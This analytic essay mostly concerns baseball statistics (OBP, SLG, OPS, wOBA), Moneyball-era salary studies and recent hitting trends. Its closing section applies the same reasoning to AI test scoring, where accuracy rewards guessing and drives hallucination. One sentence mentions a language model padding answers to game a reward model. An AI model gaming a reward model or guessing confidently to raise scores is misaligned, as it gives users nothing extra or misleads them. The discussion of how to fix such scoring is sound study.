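|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | .885 | 4.3% | 11% |
| OBP | .841 | 9.8% | 36% |
| SLG | .673 | 31.6% | 69% |

The third column gives Clemens's results. They understate how much each statistic adds, because batting average overlaps heavily with OBP and SLG, and the overlapping part cannot explain the variation in runs that those two leave unexplained. The last column avoids this problem by comparing his fits with and without each statistic. Adding batting average to the other two raises r-squared from .885 to .898, so it explains about 11% of the remaining variation. By either method, batting average adds far less than OBP or SLG.

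Batting average's small contribution was also unexpectedly negative. With OBP and SLG held constant, a team with a batting average ten points higher (.260 instead of .250, for example) scored about 12.5 fewer runs over a season. Ten more points of OBP went with 28 more runs, and ten more points of SLG with 20 more. The estimate for batting average had much wider error bars than the other two, and Clemens suspects the minus sign is an artifact of his data.

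There is a reason to expect a minus sign, however. If two players have the same OBP, the one with the higher batting average must have walked less. If they also have the same SLG, more of his hits must have been singles. *OPS*, on Tom Tango's website, compares six invented hitters who all have an OBP of .333 and an SLG of .410. One bats .313 with 20 walks and 8 home runs, and another bats .185 with 120 walks and 28 home runs. On an otherwise typical team, the .185 hitter is worth about four more runs a season than the .313 hitter.

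By Tango's numbers, a lineup of nine such hitters would score two or three fewer runs for every ten extra points of average. Clemens also found a decrease, but a much larger one, of 12.5 runs. It may well be that the decrease is real but most of Clemens's figure comes from noise, or from something like baserunning that none of the three statistics records.

For most purposes the effect is small enough to ignore. FanGraphs' *Tom Tango's Triple-Slash Conundrum* compares two hitters with 1,000 plate appearances each, an OBP of .365 and an SLG of .510. One bats .315 and the other .260. The .260 hitter has more power and nearly twice as many walks, but walks don't count as at-bats, so the same SLG applies to fewer at-bats and yields 35 fewer total bases. Both hitters have a wOBA of .367.

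### The fit from era to era

A reader then asked Clemens whether batting average had always been the weakest of the three statistics or had only recently become so. He answered in FanGraphs' *The Triple-Slash Line Conundrum by Era* by running the same regressions on four earlier periods. All figures are r-squared values with runs scored.

| Seasons | AVG | OBP | SLG | OBP and SLG | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
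| 1947–60 | .655 | .707 | .688 | .908 | .910 |
| 1961–79 | .672 | .795 | .833 | .922 | .923 |
| 1980–92 | .542 | .705 | .784 | .863 | .864 |
| 1993–2000 | .655 | .821 | .811 | .912 | .912 |
| 2010–22 | .355 | .668 | .840 | .885 | .898 |

Batting average tracked runs less closely than the other statistics in every period, but the gap used to be much smaller. In the 1950s it tracked scoring almost as well as slugging percentage did. Teams with high averages generally scored more, and someone who saw that could reasonably have looked no further. Even then, the residual test would have shown that AVG added almost nothing to OBP and SLG, as it did in every other period.

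OBP was the better single measure in 1947–60 and 1993–2000, and SLG was better in the other three periods. Mains offers a partial explanation. When teams score freely, getting on base matters most because a batter who reaches base has a good chance of scoring on a teammate's hit. When runs are scarce, it takes an extra-base hit to bring him in. The pattern is weak, though, with a correlation of only −.35 between SLG's advantage over OBP and runs per game across three-year spans, excluding the extreme early years.

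The steep drop in AVG's fit after 2000 is harder to explain. R-squared can fall even if hits keep their value, because when every team bats close to .250, batting average can't explain much of the difference between good and bad offenses. But if an extra point of average brought as many runs in 2010–22 as in 1993–2000, and everything else affecting scoring varied as much as before, the spread of team averages would have to shrink by almost half, to 54% of its former size, to take r-squared from .655 to .355.

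Clemens doesn't report how much team averages varied in each period. FanGraphs' *Player Variance by Run Environment* found that individual players' statistics tend to vary more in high-scoring seasons, which would help explain why AVG fit well in the 1990s and badly in the lower-scoring 2010s. But teams may not follow the same pattern, and AVG fit best of all in 1961–79, a period that included some very low-scoring years. Pooling that period's 19 quite different seasons may have raised AVG's figure.

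Home runs are another candidate, because batting average counts a home run the same as a single. According to Sabermiketrics' *Revisiting Guillen Number* (2026), home runs brought in 28.1% of all runs in 1992, about 36% from 1999 to 2006, a record 45.2% in 2019 and 40.7% from 2022 to 2025. Strikeouts rose at the same time and cut into the other ways of getting on base. FanGraphs' *The Era of Encroaching Dinger Reliance* reports that late in the 2017 season, teams were scoring only 2.69 runs a game by means other than home runs, the eighth-lowest figure in 68 seasons. Teams that relied more on home runs also tended to score more, with a correlation of .246 since 1960 and .365 since 2022.

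This explanation fits the direction of the change better than its timing. The home-run share rose between the 1980s and the late 1990s, but AVG's fit improved. In 2014 the share was 33.4%, lower than ten years earlier, yet 2014 falls in the period when AVG tracked runs least closely. Perhaps nearly all of the decline came after 2015, when home runs surged. Clemens pooled 2010 to 2022, so his figures can't confirm this, and he has none for 2001 to 2009. Comparing season-by-season correlations with the spread of team averages and the home-run share would help separate the two causes.

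Goodhart's law doesn't obviously apply to this decline. Batting average tracked scoring fairly well while clubs prized it, and tracked it less closely after some clubs had turned to other statistics.

### Why OPS works

OPS tracked runs scored more closely than its rivals in Mains's table, although analysts have long complained that it makes no mathematical sense. It adds two averages with different denominators, counts hits in both, and gives on-base percentage too little weight. Posnanski's *In Defense of OPS* recounts an argument about the statistic between Tango and his co-author Mitchel Lichtman. Lichtman defended it because anyone can add two numbers, and Tango replied that this is easy only because somebody has already calculated them. Neither disputed that wOBA is the better statistic.

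Dan Fox used some school algebra to explain why OPS works anyway. The Hardball Times' *Run Estimation for the Masses* simplifies OBP to hits plus walks over plate appearances (PA), treats plate appearances as at-bats plus walks, and puts both halves over a common denominator. With TB for total bases, the result is:

OPS = (TB + H + BB) / PA + (TB × BB) / (AB × PA)

The first part supplies 92 to 96% of the total. In it, a walk counts once and a single twice, since a single is both a hit and a base. A double counts three times, a triple four and a home run five. Dividing these weights by four gives .25, .50, .75, 1.00 and 1.25, which are close to Palmer's run values of .33, .46, .80, 1.02 and 1.40. Counting hits twice brings the weights closer to Palmer's, although it looks like a mistake.

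The first part of OPS looks a little closer to Palmer's values than it is, because Palmer also subtracted a quarter of a run for each out, while this part of OPS counts an out as zero. wOBA also counts an out as zero, so it is a fairer comparison. wOBA values a home run at 2.2 singles and a walk at .8 of a single, while the first part of OPS values them at 2.5 and .5. The second part of OPS, which grows with walks, makes up some of the shortfall in the value of a walk, but not all of it.

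Giving OBP more weight in OPS slightly improves how well it tracks runs. In Cybermetric's *OPS vs. 1.8 × OBP + SLG* (2011), Cyril Morong, an economics professor, tested the popular correction of multiplying OBP by 1.8 before adding SLG. For the 1996 to 2009 seasons, this raised r-squared from .897 to .907 and reduced the typical error from 26 runs a season to just under 25. Tangotiger put the best multiplier for typical players at about 1.6.

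Morong then compared OPS with wOBA and unexpectedly found that OPS tracked runs slightly more closely. For 2003 to 2012, Cybermetric (2013) reports a correlation with team runs per game of .956 for OPS and .953 for wOBA. OPS came closer to the true total for 165 of the 300 teams, which could easily be chance. But Jonathan Judge of Baseball Prospectus later repeated the comparison on more than a thousand team seasons, from 1980 through 2016, and found .944 for OPS and .933 for wOBA. His margins of error were .003 and .004, so that gap is unlikely to be chance. The two statistics predicted the next season's scoring about equally well, at .59 for OPS and .58 for wOBA.

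The result doesn't hold in every sample. In FanGraphs' *The Slash Stats*, wOBA leads .960 to .958. MacLean compared a wider range of statistics for 1970 to 1977 and got an r-squared of only .86 for both wOBA and Palmer's linear weights, against .91 for OBP multiplied by SLG. But he left outs on the bases out of Palmer's formula and times reached on an error out of wOBA. His printed version of Palmer's formula also lists a single as worth .045 runs instead of .45. MacLean acknowledges the omissions and says both statistics might deserve a higher score, so his ranking is poor evidence against either.

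According to Judge, Tango replied to Morong that OPS has an irrelevant advantage because it does not fully penalize a batter for a sacrifice fly. (Judge attributes this to OBP, but the official OBP formula counts sacrifice flies. SLG leaves them out because its denominator is at-bats.) A sacrifice fly always scores a run, so the lighter penalty helps OPS match a team's run total, but it also rewards an individual batter for the luck of having a teammate on third base.

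Judge thought this was a good point but not sufficient, because he got basically the same result after removing sacrifice flies. He also argued that hitting the ball in the air is partly a skill, and that a fly-ball out probably hurts a team less than a ground-ball out. wOBA treats all outs alike, so it may miss a real difference between them that OPS happens to capture.

Dave Studenmund, one of Judge's readers, questioned Judge's use of runs per plate appearance. A team that avoids outs gets more plate appearances, and the measure doesn't reflect that benefit, so it might favor a statistic that gives more weight to power. This can't fully explain OPS's lead, because OPS still came out slightly ahead when Morong used runs per game.

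### From teams to players

These correlations all describe teams, but clubs sign individual players, and people often apply the team results to players without noting the difference. Bucknell University's *Runs Scored* finds that OPS explains team scoring better than AVG, OBP or SLG does, and on that basis rates Mark McGwire far above Tony Gwynn, a hitter famous for his batting average. The team data don't prove that McGwire was the better hitter, though he may well have been.

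Statisticians call this kind of inference the ecological fallacy. W. S. Robinson showed in 1950 that the relationship between two variables across groups can have the opposite sign from their relationship across the individuals in those groups, as *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods* recounts. *Bats, bugs, and babies* gives an invented example in which two variables correlate at .998 across group averages and at −.07 across individuals.

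Teams are too similar to expose a statistic's errors. Each one mixes sluggers with singles hitters, and patient batters with impatient ones. In Baseball Prospectus' *OPS I Did It Again*, Colin Wyers calculated that from 1993 to 2009 players' walk rates varied almost four times as much as teams' did, and their home-run rates more than three times as much. A statistic that undervalues walks and overvalues power will rate most teams about right, because few teams are extreme in either respect, but it will misrate the many players who are.

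Wyers had already tested the values themselves. In The Hardball Times' *The great run estimator shootout (part 2)*, he searched more than fifty years of games for pairs with identical batting records except for one extra event, such as a walk or a single. He then compared the additional runs that teams actually scored with the number each statistic implied.

| Extra event | Runs observed | Implied by OPS | Implied by wOBA |
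|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | .32 | .25 | .31 |
| Single | .46 | .50 | .46 |
| Double | .72 | .86 | .75 |
| Triple | .86 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Home run | 1.36 | 1.63 | 1.39 |

wOBA is closer on every line. Wyers admits that the test isn't perfect. Every measure he tried put the triple too high, and he suspects that the games in his matched pairs were unusual in some way. He also left out stolen bases, which are more common in close games.

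Yet when Wyers ran the usual correlation with runs on the same games, ten measures all scored between .84 and .87. They included Total Average, an older statistic that counts a walk as equal to a single, and OPS, which counts it as about half of one. They can't both be right about walks, but their correlations are nearly the same. Weights that Wyers fitted by regression scored .86 while putting a double at only .61. wOBA did beat OPS, .87 to .84, perhaps because single games vary more than whole seasons, so wrong weights lower the correlation more. Wyers also applied wOBA's weights directly but converted those for OPS from a rate, which may have helped wOBA.

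A wrong weight matters more when a club compares individual players than when it compares whole teams. In 2008 the Boston Red Sox walked the most of any team and the Kansas City Royals the least, a gap of about 26 walks per 650 plate appearances. The gap between the regular players with the highest and lowest walk rates, Jack Cust and Yuniesky Betancourt, was 104. OPS undervalues each walk by .07 runs, so over 650 plate appearances this error is less than 2 runs for the teams and more than 7 for the players. Tango made a similar estimate for whole batting records. Among his invented players with the same OPS of .743, the realistic ones differed by 12 runs a season, or a little more than one win.

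Data on individual players provide direct evidence of how stable each statistic is from year to year. *The Slash Stats* followed 101 batters who had at least 500 plate appearances in each of two consecutive seasons. The correlation between one season and the next was .61 for OBP, .60 for SLG and only .44 for batting average. Batting average was therefore the hardest of the three to predict from its own past value, which matters to a club deciding what to pay a player for next season based on his last one.

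## What clubs paid for and how play changed after 2003

A club that knew what each batting event was worth in runs could pay its players accordingly. In *Moneyball*, published in June 2003, Michael Lewis argued that most clubs did not do this, which let the Oakland Athletics win often on a small budget by hiring batters who were good at reaching base. The importance of OBP was already public. Bill James and Pete Palmer had documented it by the mid-1980s, as Baseball Prospectus points out in a review of later research. Economists can check Lewis's claim about prices because baseball's salaries and playing records are public.

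### The 2004 jump

Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer published the first test of the Moneyball hypothesis in 2006 (*An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*). Audette (2020) reprints their results and repeats their calculations in *A Replication and Cross-Validation*.

Hakes and Sauer first examined how OBP and SLG related to winning. Using 150 team seasons (thirty teams over five years), they compared each team's OBP and SLG with those of its opponents. The two differences together accounted for 88% of the variation in the share of games won. The coefficients were 2.03 for OBP and .90 for SLG, so a team whose OBP was ten points (.010) better than its opponents' would win about 3.3 more games in a 162-game season, while the same advantage in SLG would add about 1.5 wins.

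Hakes and Sauer then estimated what clubs paid for by relating a hitter's OBP and SLG in one season to the logarithm of his salary in the next. They allowed for playing time, fielding position and bargaining power, which depends on how long a player has been in the major leagues. His club sets his pay for roughly the first three years, an arbitrator can settle it for the next three, and after six he becomes a free agent who can negotiate with any club. Because the estimates use the logarithm of salary, a coefficient of 2 means that ten more points (0.010) of OBP or SLG go with about 2% more pay.

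From 2000 through 2003, the coefficient for SLG was 2.45, while the one for OBP was only 0.84, too small to distinguish from zero. In 2004, the first season after the book, the OBP coefficient rose to 3.68 and the SLG coefficient fell to 2.18, so clubs had apparently corrected their undervaluing of OBP within a year.

The evidence that clubs corrected the underpayment in 2004 is weaker than its fame suggests, and much weaker than the evidence that they underpaid before then. The 2004 figure of 3.68 is based on 340 players and has a standard error of 1.60, so anything from about .5 to 6.8 is plausible. The rise from .84 to 3.68 is only 1.6 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance.

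Hakes and Sauer compared pay for OBP with pay for SLG but left out batting average, so their results can't test the common claim that clubs had been paying too much for batting average.

### Points and standard deviations

Yashiki and Nakazono (2021), in *Moneyball Revisited*, object that a point of OBP and a point of SLG are not comparable, because SLG varies almost twice as much. The standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average, is .079 for SLG and .041 for OBP among players, and .029 and .015 among teams. Gaining ten points of OBP is therefore a bigger step than gaining ten points of SLG.

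Yashiki and Nakazono propose measuring every variable in standard deviations instead of raw units. Across 874 team seasons from 1989 through 2018, the raw coefficients for winning were 1.70 for OBP and 1.08 for SLG, but the standardized coefficients were .36 for OBP and .44 for SLG. They conclude that SLG matters more, that clubs underpaid for it after 2003, and that payrolls may have become less efficient as a result.

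A raw coefficient measures the benefit of one more point of OBP or SLG, while a standardized coefficient measures the benefit of an increase of one standard deviation across the league. Neither coefficient alone shows whether clubs paid the wrong price, which depends on whether the ratio of pay for OBP to pay for SLG matches the ratio of their effects on winning.

The next table combines Hakes and Sauer's coefficients with Yashiki and Nakazono's standard deviations, a calculation that none of these studies includes. The first three rows give the figure for OBP divided by the figure for SLG. The last two give the pay ratio divided by the winning ratio, which would equal 1 if clubs paid for the two statistics in proportion to the wins they bring.

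| | Per point | Per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on winning | 2.26 | 1.17 |
| Effect on pay, 2000–03 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Effect on pay, 2004 | 1.69 | 0.88 |
| Pay relative to winning, 2000–03 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pay relative to winning, 2004 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Standardizing OBP and SLG does not remove the mispricing. SLG varies about twice as much as OBP among both teams and players, so standardizing roughly halves the ratio for pay as well as the ratio for winning. Before 2004, clubs paid about 15% as much for OBP as for SLG, relative to the wins each brought. This result depends little on Hakes and Sauer's estimate that a point of OBP is worth 2.26 points of SLG. With Tangotiger's lower multiplier of 1.6, the figure rises only to 21% for 2000–03 and is close to 100% for 2004.

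Yashiki and Nakazono's own results also suggest that clubs undervalued OBP relative to SLG. In 1989–2003, a one-standard-deviation increase in either helped a team about equally (.42 for OBP and .44 for SLG). Yet the same increases raised the logarithm of pay by .03 and .21, so clubs paid seven times as much for SLG. Yashiki and Nakazono call this market efficient because clubs paid more for the more productive skill, but a market can rank two skills correctly and still misprice them badly.

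For 2004–18, the coefficients for winning are .27 for OBP and .43 for SLG, and the coefficients for pay are .10 and .14. OBP would therefore be about 15% too expensive compared with SLG, given their effects on winning, but that is well within the margin of error. If salary is measured in dollars instead of logarithms, OBP is about two-thirds too expensive, which would support the paper's claim that clubs came to underpay for SLG. Even that mispricing is smaller than the one before 2003.

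### Whether the change lasted

Later studies disagree about how long clubs kept paying for OBP. *Beyond Moneyball* (Congdon-Hohman and Lanning, 2017) looked only at players who had just reached free agency. Its estimates appear below with those from the studies of all hitters. The coefficients mean the same as before, and standard errors for OBP are in parentheses.

| Study | Players | Seasons | OBP | SLG |
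|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hakes and Sauer | All hitters | 2000–03 | 0.84 (0.68) | 2.45 |
| | | 2004 | 3.68 (1.60) | 2.18 |
| Yashiki and Nakazono | All hitters | 1989–2003 | 0.75 (0.37) | 2.52 |
| | | 2004–18 | 2.48 (0.40) | 1.84 |
| Audette | All hitters | 2005–08 | 1.50 (1.02) | 2.88 |
| | | 2009–12 | 1.11 (1.08) | 3.19 |
| | | 2013–17 | 3.57 (1.02) | 2.12 |
| Congdon-Hohman and Lanning | Free agents | 1998–2000 | 0.65 (1.42) | 4.84 |
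| | | 2002–07 | −0.24 (1.15) | 3.84 |
| | | 2008–10 | 3.73 (1.58) | 2.95 |

In an undergraduate thesis, Audette reproduced the 2004 jump but found that it then vanished. He concludes that clubs went back to valuing OBP and SLG with little regard for wins. But each of his later periods covers only about 1,000 player seasons, so chance could explain much of the movement between them. His OBP coefficients average about 2.1 over 2005–17, not far from the 2.5 that Yashiki and Nakazono found for nearly the same years.

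Yashiki and Nakazono had about four times as many observations in each of their periods. In their data, the OBP coefficient rose by 1.7, about three times its standard error. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the same players recur from season to season. This is still the best evidence in the table that pay for OBP rose and stayed up, although Yashiki and Nakazono present their paper as evidence against the *Moneyball* account.

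Free agents' pay should be closest to a market price, but findings about it conflict. In a 2015 paper reviewed by Baseball Prospectus, Daniel Brown, Charles Link and Seth Rubin found that OBP significantly predicted free agents' salaries in six of the nine seasons from 2003 through 2011, but in only one of the seven seasons before that. They found no effect on players with less service. In *Moneyball and the Baseball Players' Labor Market*, Holmes, Simmons and Berri looked at free agents signing new contracts and found no lasting change in pay for OBP, although pay for power, measured as bases per hit, rose.

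If clubs suddenly changed their minds in 2004, the change should have been clearest in new contracts, because a player's 2004 salary may come from a deal he signed in 2001, before the book was published. Congdon-Hohman and Lanning's data on free agents don't show a sudden change either. The OBP coefficient was slightly negative for 2002–07 and clearly positive only for 2008–10, and even then the increase since 1998–2000 was not statistically significant.

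This evidence fits a gradual change better than a sudden one. Baumer and Zimbalist (2014), in *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market*, reached that conclusion from 8,824 player seasons between 1985 and 2012, using better records of players' service time than Hakes and Sauer had. They describe the 2004 spike as a blip in a trend that began before *Moneyball*. Hakes and Sauer's 2007 follow-up had already found that pay for walks was back to its 2003 level by 2006.

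By Baumer and Zimbalist's estimates, an average free-agent outfielder in 2000 would have earned about $36,000 more if he had walked or been hit by a pitch in one more plate appearance out of every hundred. In 2010 the premium was $125,000. Part of the increase came from higher salaries, but the premium also nearly doubled as a share of pay, from 1.5% to 2.8%.

Even if the rise is real, the book may not have caused it. The economist Michael Wenz suggests in his Baseball Prospectus review that the steroid scandal may have made clubs wary of spending heavily on sluggers, or that several clubs were about to discover OBP anyway as data became cheaper. He proposes checking whether clubs that employed analysts before 2003 changed less afterwards.

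### Pay for batting average

Baumer and Zimbalist did include batting average, as one of three hitting skills that overlap less than OBP and SLG do. The other two were walk rate (walks and hit batters per plate appearance) and power (total bases per hit). For each skill, they estimated how much a 1% improvement raised a player's salary and a team's runs, then divided the salary effect by the runs effect.

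| Pay relative to runs | 1985–97 | 1998–2002 | 2003–07 | 2008–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk rate | 0.51 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Power | 0.94 | 1.52 | 1.27 | 0.95 |
| Batting average | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

If clubs paid only for runs, the figures in the three rows would be equal. The figure for walks doubled and then fell a little, which Baumer and Zimbalist interpret as an overcorrection. The figure for batting average hardly changed. Surprisingly, clubs weren't overpaying for batting average just before *Moneyball*. Relative to runs, they paid about as little for it as for walks in 1998–2002, and about three times as much for power.

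Clubs may have had good reason to pay more for power than it was worth in wins. Baumer and Zimbalist note that fans find home runs more exciting than walks and singles, so a slugger may bring his club revenue beyond what it earns from the games he helps win.

Congdon-Hohman and Lanning also tested batting average by dividing each free agent's record into AVG, the part of OBP that comes mostly from walks (OBP minus AVG), and the extra bases from doubles, triples and home runs (SLG minus AVG). In 1988–90, only AVG had a clear effect on pay, with ten points worth about 2.3%. By 1998–2000 clubs were also paying for extra bases, and by 2008–10 for walks too. They still paid for hits, and ten points of AVG was by then worth 6.5%.

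These results don't show that clubs cared about batting average itself, because an extra single also raises a player's OBP and SLG. If clubs had paid only for OBP and SLG, the AVG coefficient in this test would equal the sum of the other two. It nearly did in all three periods. In 2008–10, it was 6.5, while the other two added up to 6.9. Adding AVG to a prediction from OBP and SLG also left the fit unchanged to three decimal places in every period.

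This is in effect a residual test on salaries, and batting average fails it, much as it did with runs. The 1988–90 sample had only 104 free agents, so the test could have missed a modest premium for a high average. Clubs may also have paid such a premium in earlier decades, before these data begin. But the evidence from 1985 on suggests that clubs had been overpaying for power and underpaying for walks, and it gives little support to the idea that they overpaid for batting average.

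If clubs priced players more accurately, payroll should also have become more closely related to winning. Hakes and Sauer thought it had, but Baumer and Zimbalist repeated the test with official payrolls and found no such trend. Payroll accounted for 30% of the variation in winning in 1998–2002, 26% in 2003–07 and 17% in 2008–12.

### Fewer hits, but not fewer runs than in 1968

While clubs were changing what they paid for, the league's batting average fell close to its record low. The table gives league averages, with runs, home runs, walks and strikeouts per team per game. Figures through 2025 come from The Baseball Cube, and those for 2026 come from StatMuse totals for each team's first 77 or so games.

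| | AVG | OBP | SLG | OPS | Runs | Home runs | Walks | Strikeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | .237 | .299 | .340 | .639 | 3.42 | 0.62 | 2.82 | 5.89 |
| 1999 | .271 | .345 | .434 | .778 | 5.09 | 1.14 | 3.69 | 6.41 |
| 2003 | .264 | .333 | .422 | .755 | 4.73 | 1.07 | 3.27 | 6.34 |
| 2014 | .251 | .314 | .386 | .700 | 4.07 | 0.86 | 2.89 | 7.71 |
| 2019 | .252 | .323 | .435 | .758 | 4.83 | 1.40 | 3.27 | 8.82 |
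| 2025 | .245 | .315 | .404 | .719 | 4.45 | 1.17 | 3.17 | 8.37 |
| 2026 (part) | .244 | .320 | .400 | .720 | 4.50 | 1.14 | 3.44 | 8.34 |

The major-league batting average was .244 in 2026, according to Baseball Things' *2026 MLB batting average leaders* (2026), and has been lower in only seven seasons. Seven regular players hit .300, the traditional mark of an excellent hitter, the same number as in 2024 and 2025. There were 55 in 1999 and six in 1968. There were 27 in 1953, when the majors had 16 teams instead of today's 30, according to Baseball Roundtable's *Trivia(l) Tidbit Tuesday*. Trea Turner was the only .300 hitter in the National League in 2025. He won its batting title at .304, the lowest winning average in the league's history, according to Frommer's *The lost art of MLB hitting for average* (2025).

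Teams scored 30% more runs in 2025 than in 1968, which fans still call the Year of the Pitcher. They also hit nearly twice as many home runs and drew more walks. Batting average was similar in the two seasons, but OPS was higher in 2025, at .719 compared with .639.

The low averages of 1968 and 2025 also have different causes. Excluding strikeouts from at-bats, the league hit about .288 in 1968 and .326 in 2025. Today's batters make contact less often than those of 1968 but get a hit more often when they do. The figure without strikeouts was already .324 in 2003, so extra strikeouts account for essentially the whole fall in overall average since then, from .264 to .245.

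### Pitchers, fielders and the new statistics

Players and coaches mostly credit the pitchers, according to Michigan Public's *What happened to baseball's .300 hitter?* (2025). Starting pitchers now leave the game almost an inning earlier than they did a decade ago. Batters therefore get fewer chances to learn a tired starter's pitches and face more fresh relievers, many of whom throw 97 miles an hour or more. Since about 2015, tracking machines have also helped pitchers refine the spin and movement of their pitches. The average speed of the four-seam fastball, the standard fast pitch, rose from 93.1 miles an hour in 2015 to 93.9 in 2022, according to the Butler Eagle.

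Fielders have better information too, and carry cards showing where to stand for each batter. This seems to have hurt batters relatively little. Not counting strikeouts and home runs, the league hit about .297 in 2003 and .293 in 2025, a drop that takes two or three points off the overall batting average. Fielders may have gained more than that if batters now hit the ball harder. In 2023 the league restricted the shift, in which infielders crowd the side of the field where a batter usually hits. The league average rose from .243 to .248 that year and was back at .243 in 2024.

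The new statistics could have contributed by making strikeouts more acceptable. Batting average, OPS and wOBA all treat a strikeout as no worse than any other out, but only OPS and wOBA give a batter extra credit for the home runs he may hit by swinging harder. Michigan Public reports that teams have largely decided the extra scoring is worth the strikeouts.

The timing fits this explanation only in part. Between 2006 and 2014, the league batting average dropped from .269 to .251 and strikeouts rose from 6.5 to 7.7 a game. Home runs fell from 1.11 to .86 a game, when they should have increased if batters were giving up contact for power. Better pitching seems a more likely explanation for those years. From 2014 to 2019, home runs rose by more than 60% and strikeouts by another 1.1 a game, as expected if batters were trading contact for power. But batting average stayed where it was, evidently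 because the additional home runs made up for the singles lost to strikeouts. Since 2019, home runs, strikeouts and batting average have all declined.

Better pitching may also have encouraged the power hitting. Michael Massey, an infielder for the Kansas City Royals, told Michigan Public that batters can't expect three or four hits in an inning from a pitcher as good as Detroit's Tarik Skubal, so they have to make the most of his rare mistakes. That gives batters a reason to swing for home runs that doesn't depend on OPS.

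The league can also change all these numbers from one season to the next. After the 1968 season it lowered the pitcher's mound from 15 inches to 10 and shrank the strike zone. It also added four teams, which brought weaker pitchers into the majors. In 1969 the league batted .248, OPS rose by 50 points to .689, and scoring went from 3.42 runs a game to 4.07. These large changes happened without a new statistic in use, which is a reason to doubt that the more recent decline came from what clubs were rewarding.

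### Whether batters gamed OBP or OPS

Paying for OBP gave batters a reason to inflate it. A batter could try to draw more walks by not swinging, but pitchers would soon respond by throwing strikes. Total walks don't suggest that many batters succeeded this way. They were only about 5% higher in 2009 than in 2003, well below the 2003 level by 2014, and slightly below it in 2025, though they rose in the first half of 2026. Walks also depend on pitchers, so some batters may still have become too passive.

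A batter who managed to pad his OBP with walks would still help his team, because each walk adds a runner without using up an out. Raising SLG also helps the team, because a batter can do it only by getting more bases from his at-bats, and those bases move him and his teammates toward home. A language model that pads its answers to raise its score from a reward model, however, may give the user nothing extra.

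OPS leaves a little more room for manipulation because it overvalues home runs relative to walks. Hitter B, from the earlier example, had 28 home runs and 90 walks and was worth 15 runs more than an average batter. If he had hit ten more home runs, drawn 35 fewer walks and made 25 more outs, his OPS would still be .860, but he would be worth only about 10 runs above average, a loss of roughly half a win a season for his team. To make that trade, though, he would have to hit ten more home runs, each of which scores at least one run.

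A given OPS brings about as many runs now as it did long before clubs paid for it, which suggests that batters have not learned to raise OPS without helping their teams. The league had an OPS of .719 in both 1962 and 2025, and it scored 4.46 runs a game in 1962 and 4.45 in 2025, although its batting average was 13 points lower in 2025. In the six other seasons since 1951 with an OPS within three points of .719, scoring ranged from 4.25 to 4.55 runs a game. OBP and SLG together also predicted differences in scoring between teams about as well in 2010–22 as in 1980–92.

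League averages could hide gaming by a few players. Congdon-Hohman and Lanning suggest checking more directly whether players nearing free agency change how they bat according to what clubs are paying for at the time. If players were gaming OPS, those close to free agency should gain more in OPS than in run value.

### What the league wants

Runs are a good outcome measure for a club because they win games. The league can't win more games, since every victory is another club's defeat, but it needs people to enjoy watching. A change that helps each club compete can therefore leave the league worse off if it makes games less enjoyable to watch.

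Kreidler (2026), in *early returns worrisome*, complains that teams in the 2026 season were still getting runners on base, but often because pitchers preferred a walk to throwing a hittable pitch. Kreidler adds that walks, strikeouts and home runs, which normally leave fielders with nothing to do, were all near historic highs. OBP counts a walk and a single equally, but a spectator may find the single much more fun.

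No club has much reason to give up walks and home runs to make games more entertaining while its rivals keep theirs. Only the league can change the rules for everyone, as it did in 1969 and 2023. Attendance doesn't yet suggest that low batting averages are driving people away. According to The Baseball Cube, attendance averaged 29,387 a game in 2025, below the 32,704 in 2007 but above the 28,204 in 2019, when the league batting average was seven points higher.

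## Giving right answers, wrong answers and abstentions their value in AI tests

Like batting average, an AI test can give the wrong values to the events it scores, which are right answers, wrong answers and abstentions (replies such as "I don't know").

Most tests use plain accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model never loses points by guessing. Dobson's 1871 batting formula had a similar flaw because it treated a walk like an out.

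*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that guessing raises scores most in multiple-choice tests. With ten options per question, a model that knows nothing scores 10% on average by guessing. A guess at a stranger's birthday is right only about once in 365 tries, but even that guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

### Why models keep guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy scoring is one reason models still hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state falsehoods. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

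Kalai and his co-authors make their argument in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern the model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training should teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. But developers choose between models and methods partly by test scores, and under accuracy scoring the best policy is never to abstain. An abstention always scores zero, while any answer that might be right has an expected score above zero.

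Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a false claim. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding specialist hallucination tests won't help much as long as the main tests reward guessing.

The proof shows which policy scores best, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers pursuing scores, which is harder to determine.

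### Setting the penalty

The proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive when *p* is above *t*, zero when they are equal and negative when *p* is below *t*. To get the highest expected score, a model should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise. The last column below shows the expected score for a model that is 70% likely to be right.

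| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at *p* = .7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .70 |
| .50 | 1 | .40 |
| .75 | 3 | −.20 |
| .80 | 4 | −.50 |
| .90 | 9 | −2.00 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of .75, but its formula gives 3.)

Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. The American SAT once did, and Kalai and his co-authors also list several Indian entrance exams.

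### Two models, 100 questions

Suppose Model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. If the test deducts *L* points for each wrong answer, A scores 60 − 40*L* and B scores 55 − 5*L*.

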